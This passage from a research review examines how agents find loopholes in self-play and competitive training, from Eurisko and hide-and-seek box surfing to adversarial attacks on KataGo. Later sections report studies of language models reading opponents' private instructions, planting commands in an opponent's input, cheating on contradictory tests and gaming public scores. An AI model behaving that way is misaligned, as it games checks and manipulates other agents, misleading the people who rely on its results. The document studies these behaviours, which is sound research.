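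The engineers' repair, which stopped the built-in AI from taking over at the boundary, resembles another precaution in the published benchmark. In ordinary StarCraft II, an idle unit that is attacked fires back without orders. Samvelyan and colleagues left enemy units unchanged but gave the learning team modified copies of the standard units that lack this response. Otherwise, the agents might have won some fights by standing still.

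Foerster's account is first-hand, but it appeared in 2026, seven years after the benchmark, and gives no figures for how often the units left or how many battles they won by doing so. The case was also not self-play, because the agents learned together, sharing a single set of network parameters, against an enemy that did not learn.

### A move too far away to store

The tic-tac-toe case comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues. In 1997, the final project in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin was a competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board.

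One player was a neural network developed through simulated evolution, which keeps the more successful networks and makes altered copies of them. The network took the board as input and output a move, encoded in a way that let it choose squares extremely far from the rest of the game.

Evolution produced a strategy of making such a move right away, which won many games. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. If a program stores a rectangular board at one byte per square, a stone 100,000 squares away both horizontally and vertically requires about 10 gigabytes. Students' computers in 1997 probably had far less memory than that.

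This case is hard to classify. The competition accepted the move and awarded the win, which suggests an environment exploit. But the flaw was in how the other programs stored the board, and an opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have kept playing. This resembles an opponent exploit, although the flaw was not in how the opponents chose their moves. A limit on the distance between a new stone and the existing ones would have prevented it.

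The network's opponents were other people's programs, so this was not self-play in the narrow sense. The evidence is also fairly thin. The collection identifies the class, the year and the teacher, but its account is a brief anecdote written 21 years after the event.

### Eurisko's fleets

The wargame case is much better documented. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won a national tournament of the game Traveller with a fleet designed largely by his program Eurisko, though he had never played before. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on warships, subject to more than 100 pages of rules.

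*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program designed fleets. A ship had about 50 parameters. With ten possible values for each, a single ship has 10⁵⁰ possible designs, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Eurisko began with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be the best. It made changes, simulated a battle between two fleets and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these differences into design rules, which guided the next changes.

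Each new fleet had to beat the previous one and a few randomly chosen older ones. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Eurisko then kept the design rules behind all three but gave them less weight, and tried something very different. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports about 10,000 simulated battles before the first tournament.

This is close to self-play with a pool of old opponents, like the pools used to train the sumo wrestlers. But Eurisko was learning how to design a fleet, and most of the battles involved little tactical choice. Lenat also took part in the learning. Every morning he reviewed the night's results, removed design rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent, but attributed all the innovative designs to the program.

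Several of these designs exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people, still enough to run the ship at full strength. Most ships also carried a single laser, which was useless as a weapon but absorbed damage that would otherwise have hit something important.

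The most powerful loophole was discovered by accident. In one simulation, an otherwise terrible fleet included a tiny, unarmed lifeboat that was too agile for the enemy to hit. The rules allowed ships to withdraw for repairs, so a losing player could leave the lifeboat at the front, repair everything else and restart the battle as many times as necessary. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who did some calculations and surrendered.

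Eurisko's fleet usually won without the lifeboat. It had 96 slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, while most opponents had about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko had 81 ships left after the first exchange and its opponent had 15. After the second, Eurisko had 70 and its opponent had 11. Buying many cheap ships looks more like good strategy than an exploit, even though the other players found the fleet bizarre. But Lenat thought that Eurisko had mostly found "unrealistic loopholes" with little application to real naval design.

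In 1982 the organisers banned repairs, which made the lifeboat almost worthless, and changed other rules. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out about a week before the tournament. Many of Eurisko's specific designs were now useless, but its more general design rules still worked. One was that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. Eurisko won again, this time with a fleet made up mostly of very fast, unarmoured ships.

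In his 1983 paper, Lenat was looking forward to that year's tournament and another set of rules. By the time he spoke to Johnson, he had stopped competing because the organisers had said they would end the tournament if he entered and won a third time. The two years of results suggest, though only weakly, that changing the rules of a complicated game can open new loopholes while closing old ones.

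Lenat's account is detailed and appeared within two years of the first win. Johnson adds useful details but relies on an interview with Lenat and on Lenat's paper, so he provides little independent confirmation. The 60/40 split is Lenat's own estimate. Without knowing what Lenat removed each morning, it is hard to tell which loopholes Eurisko would have found by itself.

The game's designers had not foreseen Eurisko's tricks, but Lenat wanted to win the tournament and was happy to use them, which also raises the question of whose intentions matter. This question did not arise in hide-and-seek, because the same researchers built the environment and trained the agents.

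### Later versions of hide-and-seek

If other hide-and-seek agents had also learned to surf on boxes, we would know better how easily such exploits arise, but the later environments are poor tests of this.

*Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) presents a version of the game built at about the same time as OpenAI's. Its hider learns from first-person images and can only move, turn or stand still. The best-known exploits are impossible because the hider cannot grab anything and there are no ramps. The seeker follows a fixed script, so this is also not self-play. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a simplified game that did have self-play, boxes and a ramp, but its four stages of play end before the point where box surfing appeared in OpenAI's game.

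*AgentGarten* (October 2026) uses pretrained players that act by writing short Python programs. One hider finishes preparing the scene before one seeker starts. They play in rounds of five games, and each role keeps its own, initially empty playbook of written lessons. In this kind of self-play, the agents improve through their notes while the model's parameters stay the same.

Hiders had built a shelter by round 4 (about 20 games), and seekers had used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (about 50 games). One seeker jumped from a ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer and tried again. The technical report describes no box surfing, ramp launching or escape from the play area.

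This has several possible explanations. Fifty games may be too few, even with the head start from pretraining. The Python commands may not let an agent push itself along while standing on a box. A pretrained model may be less likely to try something as odd as gripping the box under its feet. However, its training data could easily include descriptions of the 2019 experiments, in which case it would not have to discover surfing by chance.

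*AgentGarten* seems to anticipate exploits in the rules for its other environments. In one, two cars must swap ends of a narrow bridge, and the instructions state that visiting a goal repeatedly will not earn extra points. The instructions for a quarry task rule out a similar trick with rocks. These warnings concern the scoring rule, where designers can often predict problems. An unknown flaw in the physics is harder to warn about, though *AgentGarten* also calls for automatic checks, before agents practise in a new world, that a careless strategy fails there.

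### Language models with planted loopholes

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty of finding unknown flaws by adding known ones. It gives players in a collection of text-based games access to an imitation filesystem containing deliberate loopholes. Because the researchers know where the loopholes are, software can detect their use automatically.

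The two-player games have two loopholes, both open only to the one player with access to the files. That player can read a file that contains both players' private instructions, including its opponent's. It can also mislead or command its opponent by writing messages in a second file, whose contents the game adds to the opponent's input on every turn. The player's instructions tell it to follow the rules of the game and mention that the filesystem holds a scratchpad and summaries of past matches, but they do not state whether the other files are off limits.

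Roth and colleagues had five language models play against themselves in three games: Battleship, a blind auction and a conversation game in which each player tries to make the other say a secret word. They told the player with file access that its opponent was very weak, very capable or cutting-edge, or gave it no description, and they never gave the opponent a description. For each combination of model, game and description, they ran 5 to 15 sequences of three games, and the player with file access remembered the earlier games in a sequence.

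The descriptions had little effect on the hack rate, which is the share of sequences in which the player used a loophole at least once. For most models, they changed it by less than one standard error (a measure of how much a result is likely to vary by chance). The choice of model and game had a larger effect.

With so few sequences, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the true hack rate is 30 percent, the standard error is about 12 percentage points with 15 sequences and about 20 with five. The results show no sign that models cheat much more against strong opponents, but they do not rule out a difference of, say, ten points.

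In a separate evaluation, Roth and colleagues tested twelve models on a larger set of two-player games. The results for the five models from the first experiment were as follows:

| Model | Read the opponent's instructions | Edited the opponent's input |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 28.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.3% | 31.4% |

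The twelve models averaged 17.5 percent for reading and 3.8 percent for editing. GLM-5.1 read the instructions most often, in 60 percent of sequences, while five models never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for more than two thirds of the editing.

Nobody trained the models on these games, so these rates reflect tendencies the models already had and do not show that self-play leads to exploits. The exploits were also easier than those of the hide-and-seek agents, since the loopholes were in readable files and using one of them only required opening the file.

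Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity, so the reading figures are somewhat ambiguous. The editing figures are less ambiguous because the model has to write something for its opponent to see. In one game, two players had to agree on how to split two dollars. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the second file and planned to insert an instruction for its opponent to accept any offer, even one that left the opponent with nothing. The trick relies on a flaw in the environment to let the message through, and it works only if the opponent obeys.

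## Exploiting an opponent's weakness instead of the environment's

Gemini 3.1 Pro's trick needed both a flaw in the software and an opponent that would obey the message, whereas an opponent exploit needs only a weak opponent. Researchers can recognise an opponent exploit by checking whether the behaviour still works against a competent player who has never met it.

Box surfing passes this test, since it beat hiders that were already good at building forts and locking ramps. An opponent exploit should fail it, because the new player can win with ordinary good play. But a sound new strategy would also pass, so passing does not prove that the environment has a flaw. The replacement should also have been trained differently from the original, because programs trained the same way can share a weakness.

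Game theorists measure such weakness as exploitability, which is how far a policy π can fall below the result that perfect play guarantees:

exploitability(π) = v − min u(π, σ)

Here u(π, σ) is the average payoff of π against an opponent σ, the minimum is over all possible opponents, and v is the payoff that perfect play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, and so has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 per round to the same opponent. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

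A large game has too many possible opponents to search through them all, but any opponent that beats a policy π gives a lower bound on π's exploitability. Researchers therefore train an opponent, called an adversarial policy, specifically to beat π.

### Losing to an opponent on the ground

Gleave and colleagues froze the policies of agents that Bansal's team had trained by self-play, then trained a new attacker against each one. The attacker could observe its victim's actions but not the inside of its network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many as the victim had.

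The humanoid in this experiment stopped a runner in 86 percent of matches, while an ordinary self-play opponent stopped the same runner in only 47 percent. In the penalty shoot-out, the adversary played in goal and also beat kickers without ever standing up. Sumo wrestlers lose if they fall, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of matches, but the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of its matches against two others, less than ordinary opponents did.

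To test whether the runner was reacting to the sight of its opponent, the researchers replaced the runner's observation of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Runner | Ordinary opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | About 1% |

Blinding the runner made it perform worse against an opponent that physically blocked it, but almost completely protected it from the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner saw, with hardly any physical obstruction. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1 percent of matches in this game and in sumo, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. In some penalty shoot-outs, however, these opponents won 30 to 50 percent of the time, so the kickers were failing partly on their own.

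Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10 percent, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary opponent. Training against both opponents largely prevented this. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries, which beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner. The new adversaries lay where the runner would trip over them, which is closer to blocking than what the first adversary did.

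### A superhuman Go program

The humanoids were not very good athletes, so stronger agents might be safe from this kind of exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Go players compete for territory and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than any human.

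The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and often didn't drop until one move before the capture.

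This cyclic attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the game is fair, KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 0.95 out of a possible 1. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so the cyclic attack exploits a weakness in its opponent. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These figures understate the shared weakness, because people adapted the attack by hand and beat both programs. The choice of replacement opponent matters, because the attack might have looked like a good strategy if the only replacements had been other self-play programs.

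One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received two extra stones in a 2026 match against KataGo and won two games to one, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

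### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

Wang and colleagues' first successful adversary is harder to classify. Training it took only 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. This adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in the large area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the automatic count gave the adversary the win. The games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, designed for computer play, under which KataGo received no points for the territory containing those stones. Human players usually agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would probably have won the same games if they had been scored that way.

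KataGo lost under scoring rules it should have been able to handle, so the rules are hard to blame for the loss. Its network receives the rules as input, and it had trained on this set at least as often as on any other. The researchers had also turned off the optional features that make it pass more like a human.

Amateurs also beat this adversary, since a competent player who knows the rules can capture the stray stones before passing. It therefore counts as an opponent exploit under the test, which seems the better description. But it depends on the scoring rule much more than the cyclic attack does. It would fail under human scoring even against an unchanged KataGo, whereas losing a ring of stones is disastrous under either system.

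Wang and colleagues modified KataGo without changing the rules of Go. They stopped it from passing while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But passing is sometimes correct, so the change created a new weakness. In a position called seki, whoever moves first in the contested area loses stones. The modified KataGo had to move anyway, and another adversary learned to set up these positions. Training against the modified KataGo also produced the cyclic attack, which worked just as well against the unmodified version.

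### Later defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against a new version using just 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47 percent of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others, and new attackers beat all three. One of the other two alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly.

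| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker of the series, cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker, cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

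In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. As with passing, the loss involves a particular rule, but it is again hard to blame the rules, because KataGo's network receives information about which moves that rule forbids.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker used less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing budget, but the attacker's win rate fell to 4 percent when the program searched 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took fairly little computing. The defended programs still failed against variations that a human would handle just as easily.

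Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even when they give the programs a nine-stone head start (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark suggests that the weakness may persist, but confirming this would require testing a current version.

### Cycling, forgetting and AlphaStar's league

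The vision transformer result makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may never try the odd moves that would expose a shared mistake.

Self-play can also fail by cycling. An agent that trains only against its latest copy in rock-paper-scissors keeps beating its predecessor, but every policy it learns has an exploitability of 1.

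Training against the whole history changes this. Suppose the pool contains one copy that plays rock and one that plays paper. Against a random member of the pool, paper earns 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the agent adds another paper. Scissors becomes the best reply once there are enough papers, then rock once there are enough scissors. Over time the pool approaches equal shares of rock, paper and scissors. The safe policy is to imitate a randomly chosen member of the pool, since the latest copy still plays only one move and is easy to beat.

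Agents can forget even when skill is transitive, as Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner did, and keeping old opponents in training helps here too. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round defence, the program's training data included games from every earlier round, and with enough search it could usually beat all the earlier attackers, but it still lost to the new one. Training against old opponents helps a program retain its defences against tactics that have already been tried, but doesn't expose it to new ones.

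DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, using opponents meant to look for weaknesses. AlphaStar lost a live match to the professional player MaNa in January 2019 and reached the game's highest league later that year. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes the method. The main agents played against themselves and a growing pool of past agents, and they played more often against the agents that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained alongside them. Main exploiters played against the main agents to look for their weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole pool.

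An exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. If a crude early attack beats the main agent, the exploiter can use it every time. A frozen copy of the exploiter then joins the pool, and the main agent has to learn a defence. This resembles the attack on KataGo, except that the victim keeps learning.

Wang and colleagues list leagues among the methods that may be more robust than ordinary self-play but require more computing. The increase could be large, because a league can only correct the weaknesses its exploiters find, and in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

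### Why self-play scores miss the problem

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) gives a small example of an agent getting much worse while its self-play score barely changes. Two agents move around a 10-by-10 grid, painting each tile they occupy, and can lock a tile so that the opponent cannot repaint it. Whoever owns more tiles after 250 steps wins. Each agent has its own network, and both learn together using Proximal Policy Optimization.

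After 8,000 episodes, one of the agents won 73.5 percent of games against an opponent that chose its actions at random. After 12,000 episodes it won only 21.6 percent. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 percent throughout.

The self-play win rate could hardly have revealed a decline in play. Like the reward curve in hide-and-seek, it measures only how the two players compare, so it stays near 50 percent if both get worse together.

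Singh attributes the collapse to the agents specialising in each other's habits, and describes the result as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. The policies cannot be an equilibrium of the game scored only on winning, because an equilibrium policy in a fair zero-sum game at least breaks even on average against every opponent, including a random one. The agents may have reached a local equilibrium, in which small changes to either policy don't help, or an equilibrium that reflects the extra rewards they received for painting and locking tiles.

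A high self-play score can be just as misleading. In another run, Singh fed the network raw inputs instead of scaling them to the same range. By episode 8,400, the agent was winning 97 to 100 percent of recent games against its partner, but it finished with a 12.6 percent win rate against the random opponent.

To remedy this, Singh replaced the training partner with a random player in 20 percent of episodes. Across ten runs, the agents won an average of 77.1 percent of games against a random opponent, with individual runs ranging from 55.7 to 93.9 percent. The improvement is large, but the agents had practised against the same kind of opponent used in the test, so it is little evidence of how they would do against others. The original collapse was also seen in only a single run of one simple game.

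Regular matches against a fixed outside opponent would have exposed this collapse, but probably not KataGo's weakness, because KataGo easily beats ordinary opponents. Players had practised against it and used it to analyse their games for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they trained an adversary to look for weaknesses.

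## Does competition make agents more likely to find loopholes?

Competition might expose flaws in environments much as a trained adversary exposed the one in KataGo. Box surfing is the usual example. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As opponents improve, the ordinary ways of winning stop working.
2. Unusual ways of winning then become more valuable by comparison, including any that depend on a flaw in the environment.
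3. The opponent keeps improving, so the agent never runs out of reasons to try something new.
4. Agents in competition therefore find loopholes that an agent with a fixed task would leave alone.

Each of the four steps is plausible, and hide-and-seek seems to fit them all. But no published experiment appears to have trained agents with and without a learning opponent and compared how many loopholes they find. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that agents tend to find loopholes when ordinary methods fail and training lasts long enough. Either a learning opponent or a difficult task can create those conditions.

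### When ordinary methods fail

The first two steps rest on the idea of a challenge, which Leibo and colleagues use to define autocurricula. In one of their examples, a player has two strategies that lead to the same outcome, so it has nothing to learn. When the other player switches strategy, the first player's two strategies have different payoffs, and learning the better one becomes worthwhile.

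The same thing can happen to a loophole. Suppose a seeker that enters a fort by ramp sees the hiders for 60 of the 144 scored steps, while a seeker that surfs in clumsily sees them for 40. A step with hiders in view is worth two points more than a step without, so surfing earns 40 points less than using a ramp, and training discourages it. If the hiders then lock the ramps away and the seekers' usual methods never reveal anyone, the same surfing earns 80 points more than those methods. Training now reinforces surfing, although it works no better than before.

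However, this calculation does not require the hiders to learn anything. A designer could build a closed fort, put two motionless hiders inside and lock the ramps on the far side of the arena. The comparison between surfing and the usual methods would be the same.

Roth and colleagues, who also planted loopholes in single-player puzzles, found some evidence that difficulty alone can have this effect. They gave five language models three puzzles: Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Each puzzle had a bug in its code and a hidden file containing the solution. The Wordle bug, for example, made the game accept words that were too short and fill in the missing letters correctly. The researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and the 15-puzzle by adding shuffles. For most models and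 puzzles, the share of games in which the model used a loophole rose steadily over five levels of difficulty.

Each combination of model, puzzle and level had only 10 games, so the individual rates are rough. The general pattern still matches the second step's prediction, and it appeared without any opponent.

Raising the stakes had much less effect. Roth and colleagues told some models that they would be replaced if they failed. This made little difference overall, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under more pressure. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found something similar with 20 small coding tasks. One test in each task contradicted the written specification, so a correct program could not pass every test. Ozer and Nti told some models that they had failed repeatedly and threatened others with shutdown. After correction for multiple testing,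 neither this pressure nor a note that a human would check the work had a statistically significant effect on cheating.

In those tasks, an honest solution could not count as a success, whatever the pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent, while two Claude models never cheated. Ozer and Nti then added a sentence stating that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it. With that sentence added, no model cheated in any of the 280 episodes, including those of two further models. The sentence may have worked by making an honest solution count as a success again, which would fit the argument, or the models may have treated it as a clearer instruction.

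These results apply only loosely to hide-and-seek, because a language model has already learned what cheating on a test looks like, while a seeker has to discover surfing by trial and error. The Claude results also show that a model does not always turn to a loophole when another route is blocked, even if the loophole is easy to find.

### What an improving opponent adds

The third step is about how long the search continues. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, work out when an agent benefits from facing better opponents. They describe a game by a function φ(v, w), which is positive if agent v tends to beat agent w. The game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that

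φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In such a game, the same policy is best against every opponent, because whatever w is, the agent does best by making f(v) as large as possible. The function φ covers the environment as well as the two players, so exploiting a flaw that helps against everyone raises f and is part of the best reply to any opponent, weak or strong. In this model, competition can affect only whether the agent gets far enough to find such a loophole, not how useful the loophole is.

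That can still matter a great deal, because an agent learns little from an opponent it has far outgrown. Balduzzi and colleagues explain this with the Elo rating system, in which the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

The constant α sets how steeply the chance of winning, P, rises. The slope at any point is αP(1 − P), which determines how much a small improvement helps. It is 0.25α for an agent that wins half its games and about 0.01α, or 25 times smaller, for one that wins 99 percent. An agent with a weak fixed opponent will therefore learn to win by ordinary means and then nearly stop learning, possibly long before it finds a loophole. Self-play avoids this by supplying an opponent of similar strength.

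The slope is just as small for an agent that loses 99 percent of its games. So an opponent that blocks every ordinary way to win can also leave the agent with very little to learn from. This may be another reason the seekers took so long to discover surfing.

Agents in self-play may also keep searching without broadening their search, since they can cycle through the same few tactics. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part, so most games carry some of this risk. Leibo and colleagues list whether autocurricula produce enough variety as an open question.

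Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three other training methods in two games about allocating resources. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player spreads 10 coins over three areas and tries to have more coins than the opponent in most of them. With the same computing budget, self-play did worst in both games when the researchers counted only its final agent. When they counted every agent it had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the alternatives in Blotto. But all four methods trained against opponents from their own history, so the experiment compared ways of choosing opponents and did not test training against a fixed one.

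The same paper describes how competition could even divert agents from flaws in the environment. The best of the four methods trains each agent against the opponents it already beats or ties with. If every agent has its own weakness, this produces a large population of specialists whose tricks work on only one opponent. Finding these tricks leaves the agents less time to find something that works on everyone.

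Opponents can also learn to block a loophole, as the hiders did by locking every box. Competition could therefore increase the number of loopholes agents discover while reducing how often they use them. Someone who looked only at the last day of training might see very little surfing and conclude that competition had helped prevent it. Exploits that opponents cannot block should last longer, so those still in use at the end may be a biased sample of what agents found.

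The timing in hide-and-seek also raises doubt about the third step. About 270 million episodes passed between ramp defence and box surfing, and Baker and colleagues report no new hider strategy in between. The hiders were probably still getting better at building forts and locking ramps, but the seekers faced much the same obstacle throughout. If the hiders had stopped learning after ramp defence, the seekers might have discovered surfing just as quickly, or perhaps sooner, because they would have been practising against a stable target.

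The hiders would still have contributed, because they created the obstacle. A designer who had not thought of ramp defence would not have built an arena with every ramp locked far from the fort. Competition may therefore contribute mainly by producing difficult situations that nobody planned, in which agents then find loopholes through a long search.

### Loopholes without an opponent

Agents often find loopholes when they have no learning opponent. The StarCraft units that left the battlefield were fighting a scripted enemy. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) examined coding agents that could see a public score for their work while researchers also measured performance on hidden data. The agents exploited the public score in 403 of 1,326 runs, or about 30 percent. Exploitation occurred in all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 agents, and more capable agents tended to exploit the score more.

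Training seems to matter as well. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of language models on eight tasks that could be gamed. The second model in each pair was produced by giving the first further training, which included reinforcement learning, on material such as maths and coding problems. In one task, a customer service assistant could improve its ratings by sending the rating link only to customers who seemed happy.

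In all four pairs, the later model gamed its tasks 32 to 170 percent more often than the earlier one. The average increase was larger on coding tasks (301 percent) than on other tasks (43 percent), perhaps because the models had trained on similar problems. Some earlier models also struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill. Either way, reinforcement learning made exploits more common without a rival agent.

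Self-play is hard to compare with other training because the most famous self-play systems trained for a very long time and became highly skilled. If long training and skill both lead to loopholes, self-play would be associated with more of them even if competition itself had no effect.

The well-known cases are also a selected sample. Dharna and colleagues mostly looked for behaviour that surprised researchers who were working on something else, and they do not present their collection of anecdotes as complete. This approach is sensible if the aim is to learn from surprises. But nobody recorded how many similar projects produced no surprise, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common exploits are, with or without competition.

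Differences in which exploits get noticed and published could easily make competition seem to produce more of them. Suppose equal numbers of competitive and single-agent projects exist, and one in ten of each runs into an exploit. If researchers write up half of the competitive cases and a tenth of the others, the published competitive cases will outnumber the rest five to one. A bias like this is quite possible, because a chase between two teams makes a better video than a program passing a faulty test. Researchers who use self-play also have to watch the games to find out what their agents have learned, which gives them more chances to notice odd behavior.

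### How much training hide-and-seek needed

Baker and colleagues measured how the scale of training affected progress, but only up to the fourth stage, ramp defence. With their default settings, agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach it. That is somewhat more than the roughly 110 million episodes at which ramp defence began in their main account, possibly because the behaviour had to be well established to count in the scaling test. The network was small by current standards, with 1.6 million parameters.

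They then varied the batch size. The default batch contained 64,000 chunks of experience, each ten steps long, or about as much experience as one agent gets in 2,700 full games. With larger batches, agents reached ramp defence in much less time because the network needed fewer updates. They needed a similar number of episodes at all batch sizes down to 32,000 chunks. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, they did not reach it. Baker and colleagues describe these runs as never converging, while OpenAI says more cautiously that they did not reach the fourth stage "in the allotted number of episodes".

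A plausible explanation is that useful tactics are rare at first. If a seeker gets into a fort by ramp once in 1,000 games, a default batch contains two or three examples on average. A batch of 8,000 chunks covers only about 333 games, so two out of three batches of that size would probably contain no examples, and random variation in everything else could obscure the few successes.

These results show that competition was not enough by itself. The game, the rewards and the opponents' ability to learn were the same in the small-batch runs, but the agents did not even complete the ordinary strategies that came before box surfing. The results do not measure how batch size affects exploits, because box surfing came much later than ramp defence.

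A team could also easily miss an exploit by stopping training early. At the speed of the default run, the 380 million episodes before box surfing appeared would have taken about 98 hours. A team that stopped after a day and a half would have seen ramp defence and might have reported that box surfing did not occur.

In another example, the food protection game, hiders learned to trap the seekers in a corner after 70 billion samples. The trap appeared after 35 billion samples when the researchers removed the penalty for approaching the wall, and after 140 billion when they applied the penalty throughout the game. If they had stopped every run at 50 billion samples, they would have found the trap in only one of the three versions, although all three were equally competitive.

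### Agents trained on curiosity

Baker and colleagues also compared hide-and-seek with training that rewards curiosity. This comparison comes closer to testing the effect of competition, because the curiosity training uses the same kind of arena and objects without a contest between teams.

They mainly used count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely visited. The computer keeps a count N of visits to each situation, and the agent receives

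r = 0.1 / √N

The first visit to a situation earns 0.1 points and the hundredth earns 0.01. The researchers had to decide what counts as a situation. The simplest version used only the boxes' positions on the floor. A second added the boxes' rotation and velocity. A third, with one to three agents, used everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe.

The agents moved around and pushed boxes most in the simplest version. They did both substantially less as the description became more detailed, and box movement fell the most. This is probably because a detailed description makes almost every situation count as new. Baker and colleagues divided each measurement into 30 bins, so a single box has 30 × 30 = 900 possible positions. Three more measurements would raise this to about 24 million combinations. They then compressed the descriptions, which reduces the number, but an agent could still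 find many new combinations without moving the boxes much.

The researchers also tried random network distillation, which copes better with detailed observations. One network, with fixed random parameters, turns each observation into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict that list. The prediction tends to be worse for unfamiliar observations, so the agent receives the prediction error as its reward. This method did slightly better than counting with the full observations.

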